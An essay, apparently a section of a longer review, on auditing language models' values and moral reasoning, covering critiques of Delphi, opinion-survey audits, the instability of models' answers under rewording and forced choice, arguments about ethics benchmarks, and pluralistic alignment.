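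The evidence on which values models have is less settled. The review describes models as generally inclined to avoid harm, weigh consequences and put fairness first. That description fits the liberal leaning in OpinionQA better than the conservative one that Abdulhai and colleagues reported, but it is too general to decide between them. The preference for American opinions is even harder to generalize to the models of 2026, because it depends on the training text and raters that a company chose for a particular model. Finding out whether a current chatbot shares it requires asking that chatbot the questions in several wordings and more than one language.

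## Whether measurement escapes the objections

The complaint that Delphi prescribed morality has little force against a value audit, which doesn't judge whether anyone is right. The other complaints can still apply, because an audit can also represent a narrow range of people, leave out context or try to measure something that doesn't exist.

### The people and the questions

Auditors usually have better human data than Delphi's builders had, since Pew and the World Values Survey try to sample whole countries. But the choice of questions can still reflect a narrow population. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models. Almost all the theoretical frameworks behind the tests came from Western philosophy and psychology. A questionnaire about five moral foundations can show that a model differs from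 people in Lagos on those five, but not that people in Lagos care more about something the questionnaire leaves out.

The scoring can mislead too. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' representations of countries with survey data on six cultural dimensions. The models gave all the countries similar scores, near the middle of almost every scale. Suppose one country scores 52 out of 100 on a dimension and another scores 85, and a model gives both 50. The model seems to represent the first country very well, even though it does not distinguish between the two. The researchers therefore designed a measure that also considers how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

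### Cases with the relevant facts picked out

Context-stripping is common in the 69 papers. Fixed test cases were used in 66 of them, artificial dilemmas in 37, and real cases in only 14. Snoswell and colleagues found just one paper that required models to pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information. In the others, the researchers had already selected those facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. Only three papers tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information, and ClarifyDelphi is the clearest example.

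This objection is weaker against an audit based on an opinion poll, because the respondents answered the same short question as the model. But it matters when someone uses the result to predict how a chatbot will behave. For example, a woman who asks for advice about her sister may write three pages and mention the decisive fact in passing.

Researchers evidently kept scoring models' verdicts after they began measuring values. In 52 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared models' judgments with some reference answer, and 34 of the papers date from 2024 alone. These figures mostly describe tests of moral ability, not value audits, because the review left out some studies that looked only at a model's alignment or its moral and cultural identity.

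### Whether there is a stable view to measure

The linguists doubted that Delphi's words expressed any view. For audits, this doubt becomes a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A questionnaire can reveal a model's values only if the model has fairly steady tendencies.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Researchers had given the test to language models in twelve earlier papers, and in ten of these they had instructed the models to pick an option.

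Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction that forces a model to choose. Four of the ten models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT, gave no usable answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model gave none about a quarter of the time. In 95 of the 100 unusable answers the researchers read, the model said it couldn't hold opinions, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. A forced choice therefore records a position that many of these models wouldn't otherwise have taken.

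The team then focused on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which had complied most readily. They asked about each proposition in ten slightly different wordings, first as a multiple-choice question and then as a request for a blog post, podcast comment or similar text with a clear stance. The table shows the number of propositions on which the answers conflicted.

| Out of 62 propositions | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
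|---|---|---|
| Both agreement and disagreement across wordings, multiple choice | 23 | 14 |
| Both agreement and disagreement across wordings, open text | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agrees in multiple choice, mostly disagrees in open text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagrees in multiple choice, mostly agrees in open text | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Changing the wording could move either of the two models tested by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020 on the test's chart.

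All 42 reversals between the formats went from agreement to disagreement. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the open answers by hand and classed 79 percent as disagreement. This suggests that much of the difference came from a tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against them in essays, and not from two sets of political opinions. If so, neither format measured the models' politics very well.

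Both models, however, stayed in the test's "libertarian left" quarter whatever the wording of the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. So the direction of a leaning may be more reliable than its size. But agreement between questionnaires can't show that models lean the same way in essays, where most of the changes that Röttger and colleagues saw on economic issues were towards the right.

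### Small changes in method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five more capable models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries, and either reversed the order of the options or changed whether the models replied with a number or the full text. These changes often had a larger effect than the differences between countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model whose answers look closer to Germany's than to Japan's might therefore look closer to Japan's when the options are reversed.

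Countries were also grouped by one or two cultural dimensions to test whether a few dimensions predict the rest. These groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. This was true of both the human data and the models' answers, so it is a warning about short questionnaires in general.

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues retested this finding by having GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. It again showed unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

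Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely created the preference. That seems a valid criticism of calling the bias "deeply ingrained", but the neutral answer isn't conclusive either. A developer would want a model to give that answer, and an employer who says he treats all applicants alike may still favour some of them.

The team's test of steering is less convincing. They prompted models to answer as people from particular countries would, and the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other (1.94 times with an optimised prompt). But each model gave a single answer per question, while the countries' figures appear to be averages over many people. One Brazilian's answers might well be further from the Brazilian average than the Mexican average is.

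Neither team thinks researchers should stop auditing. Khan and colleagues recommend that auditors register their methods in advance and let others try to overturn the results. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims". For example, an auditor could report what one model wrote when asked for political blog posts, rather than claim that the model is left-wing. They also suggest that better-trained future models may be more consistent. Companies have since replaced all the models in both studies, so auditors have to check how consistent each new one is.

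### Stated values and actual choices

People often fail to act on the values they profess, and a questionnaire would not detect the same failure in a model. Khan and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour with a simulated hiring task. They used GPT-4o to rewrite technology workers' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, making 100 pairs for each of six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters.

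The models' preferences were unstable here too. When the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, the ratings changed significantly on three of the six dimensions. Changing the model's assigned role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also changed them on three, although the role shouldn't affect how good a letter is. Observing models' choices therefore doesn't easily solve the unreliability of questionnaires. The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether a model that endorses individualism in a survey prefers the individualist applicant.

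Snoswell and colleagues state that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act accordingly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), on decisions in organisations, reports that in one domain models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's, so the decisions alone couldn't have shown which values the models were applying. An audit of survey answers is even weaker evidence of what a model will do when it screens applicants or spends money.

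### Benchmarks without a right answer

Three-quarters of the papers in the survey scored models against a reference answer, often the pooled judgment of crowdworkers. Snoswell and colleagues are aware of the complaint that crowdworkers are unrepresentative, but consider pooling their judgments a deeper problem. Majority judgments can contradict each other even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose Sam texted his brother late one night that he would drive him to the airport, and now Sam has a bad cold. Three people agree that Sam must drive only if the text was a promise and a promise would bind him despite the cold.

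| | The text was a promise | A promise would bind him despite the cold | He must drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model trained on the bottom row would learn that Sam has made a binding promise but needn't keep it. An audit that reports the shares (two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third) contains no contradiction, because it makes no claim about what Sam should do.

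In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. A benchmark needs correct answers, but philosophers design moral dilemmas without them, to show where theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics conflict. Researchers who use public opinion instead, as some have done with the Moral Machine's data, measure agreement with the respondents. To call this ethics, they have to assume moral realism, the disputed view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Even if there are such facts, a test can't cover the endless variety of situations, and missing a rare one could lead to serious harm.

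The argument is good, but "impossible" is too strong. LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether moral realism is true, so they show that benchmark builders have made a contested assumption, not that the assumption is false. Their point about rare situations also applies to driving tests, which leave out almost every road but still identify some people who shouldn't be driving. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still want to know whether a model ever recommends poisoning a neighbour. However, the argument counts heavily against a leaderboard on which a model with 91 points is "more ethical" than one with 89.

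Value audits mostly escape this objection, since they need only facts about what people said. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone and researchers then have to say whose they mean.

### Scoring the reasoning

Some researchers want to keep scoring models morally, but by a better standard than agreement with a label. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini published a plan for this in *Nature* in 2026 with Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and others. May explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that a model shows moral performance if it gives appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them because of the considerations that matter.

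The team wants new questions designed to expose models' mistakes, since published moral tests and discussions of them are already in the training data. They also want testers to vary the details of each case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the surprise party is added to the case, but not when only the day is changed.

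Snoswell and colleagues would hold a model to the standards that people in a diverse society hold each other to. Its verdicts should stay within a reasonable range and be consistent across similar cases, it should support them with adequate reasons, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones. In 27 of the 69 papers, researchers assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, usually by asking people to rate it. None of the researchers checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually produced its verdict.

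*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a more detailed scoring method. The researchers had 13 models write a marking scheme for each of 500 dilemmas. Each scheme had at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to 3, and did not rely on an explicit moral theory. For the woman who wonders whether to tell her sister about an affair, such a scheme might give 3 points for considering how her sister would feel if she found out later, and subtract 2 for assuming the rumour is true.

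Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict doesn't remove the moral judgment. Whoever gives 3 points for honesty and 1 for loyalty has already judged honesty more important. The researchers also told the models that the criteria should reflect what "most good responses" would include, which makes a kind of consensus the standard again. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT Lab, reports that recent tests lead to different conclusions about what models can do because they define moral competence differently.

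Like the older project, these proposals aim to judge some moral outputs better than others, and their designers have practical uses in mind. UAB Reporter gives the example of allocating organ transplants, and Snoswell and colleagues hope that good examples of moral reasoning will help to train better models. But the proposals don't treat a crowdworker's label as the truth or present a moral standard as a mere description. Critics can dispute a written criterion, which they could not do with a bare verdict such as "it's wrong". The proposals don't resolve the complaint by Talat and colleagues that nobody answers for the verdict itself. May's team also accept that no clever test can solve the problem of moral differences between cultures, and suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate tests.

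### When a description becomes a target

When a developer trains a model to score better on an audit, the audit no longer just describes the model. Santurkar and colleagues had warned against this. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), including Liwei Jiang of the Delphi team, argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that it can sometimes be a good idea. They define three ways a model could reflect people's different values, each of which addresses a different objection to verdict systems.

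| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Objection it addresses | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | One view, usually the majority's, passes for the correct one | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | Everyone gets one narrow group's values | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | A majority label hides disagreement | Which population to match |

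The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Where prejudice against Roma is common, refusing to rent them a flat would pass that test, though the definition allows the developer to rule it out on other grounds. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a model gives weak and strong views the same standing. Within two years, the definition had become a training objective. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a small model to give several perspectives in one response.

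Steering helps people whose values differ from a model's default, and it supplies some missing context by specifying whose norms an answer should follow. But a model can respond to a steering instruction without representing anyone well. When answering as a Russian, Anthropic's model rejected sex between unmarried adults far more often than Russians do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes responding to a request from fulfilling it, and says that each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence.

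For distributional pluralism, the aim is that

*P*(*y* | *x*, model) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, population)

for every question *x* and answer *y*. This is the quantity that many opinion audits already estimate. It suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it would make an odd adviser. If 70 percent of the population think an act wrong, the model should tell about seven users in ten that it's wrong and the other three that it's fine. Each user sees one answer and no sign of the split. ChatGPT's contradictory advice about trolleys, which Krügel and colleagues treated as a fault, would be correct behaviour if it occurred in the right proportions.

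Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. Suppose 20 percent of people in one country and 80 percent in another think an act is wrong. The first country has three times as many people and supplies 90 percent of a chatbot's users. The target is 35 percent if every person counts equally, 50 percent if each country does, and 26 percent if only users count. All three figures are accurate, and no further polling could show which one the chatbot ought to match. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population for ChatGPT should be but don't answer. Two years later, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still described the question of whose values to use as important and unaddressed.

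Developers affect how closely a model's answers match people's even when they choose no target. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' answers and people's before and after the training that turns models into assistants. A lower distance means a closer match. For American opinion, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. It rose in nearly every other comparison too. The measure may account for part of the rise, since the training also made the models more certain and such measures can favor spread-out answers.

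### The authority of a score

Readers can trust a percentage as uncritically as some visitors trusted Delphi. Röttger and colleagues note that the press has taken a wide interest in models' political biases, yet eight of the twelve papers they reviewed didn't report the settings used to generate the answers. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public documents, uses the term "moral compression" for turning many people's disagreements into a portable principle or score. Whoever does the compressing also decides what form any remaining disagreement can take. An auditor does something like this when reducing 1,498 questions to one similarity score.

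The auditors' best defence is that they publish how they reduce opinions to a score. A reader of OpinionQA can see which questions it used, which groups it compared the model with and how it calculated the distance, and can repeat the work with other choices. Khan and colleagues did much the same with GlobalOpinionQA when they used its questions to show how easily the format changes the answers. Nobody could have examined Delphi's "it's wrong" in that way. The defence doesn't cover a company that audits its model privately and then trains it to match a population it never names.
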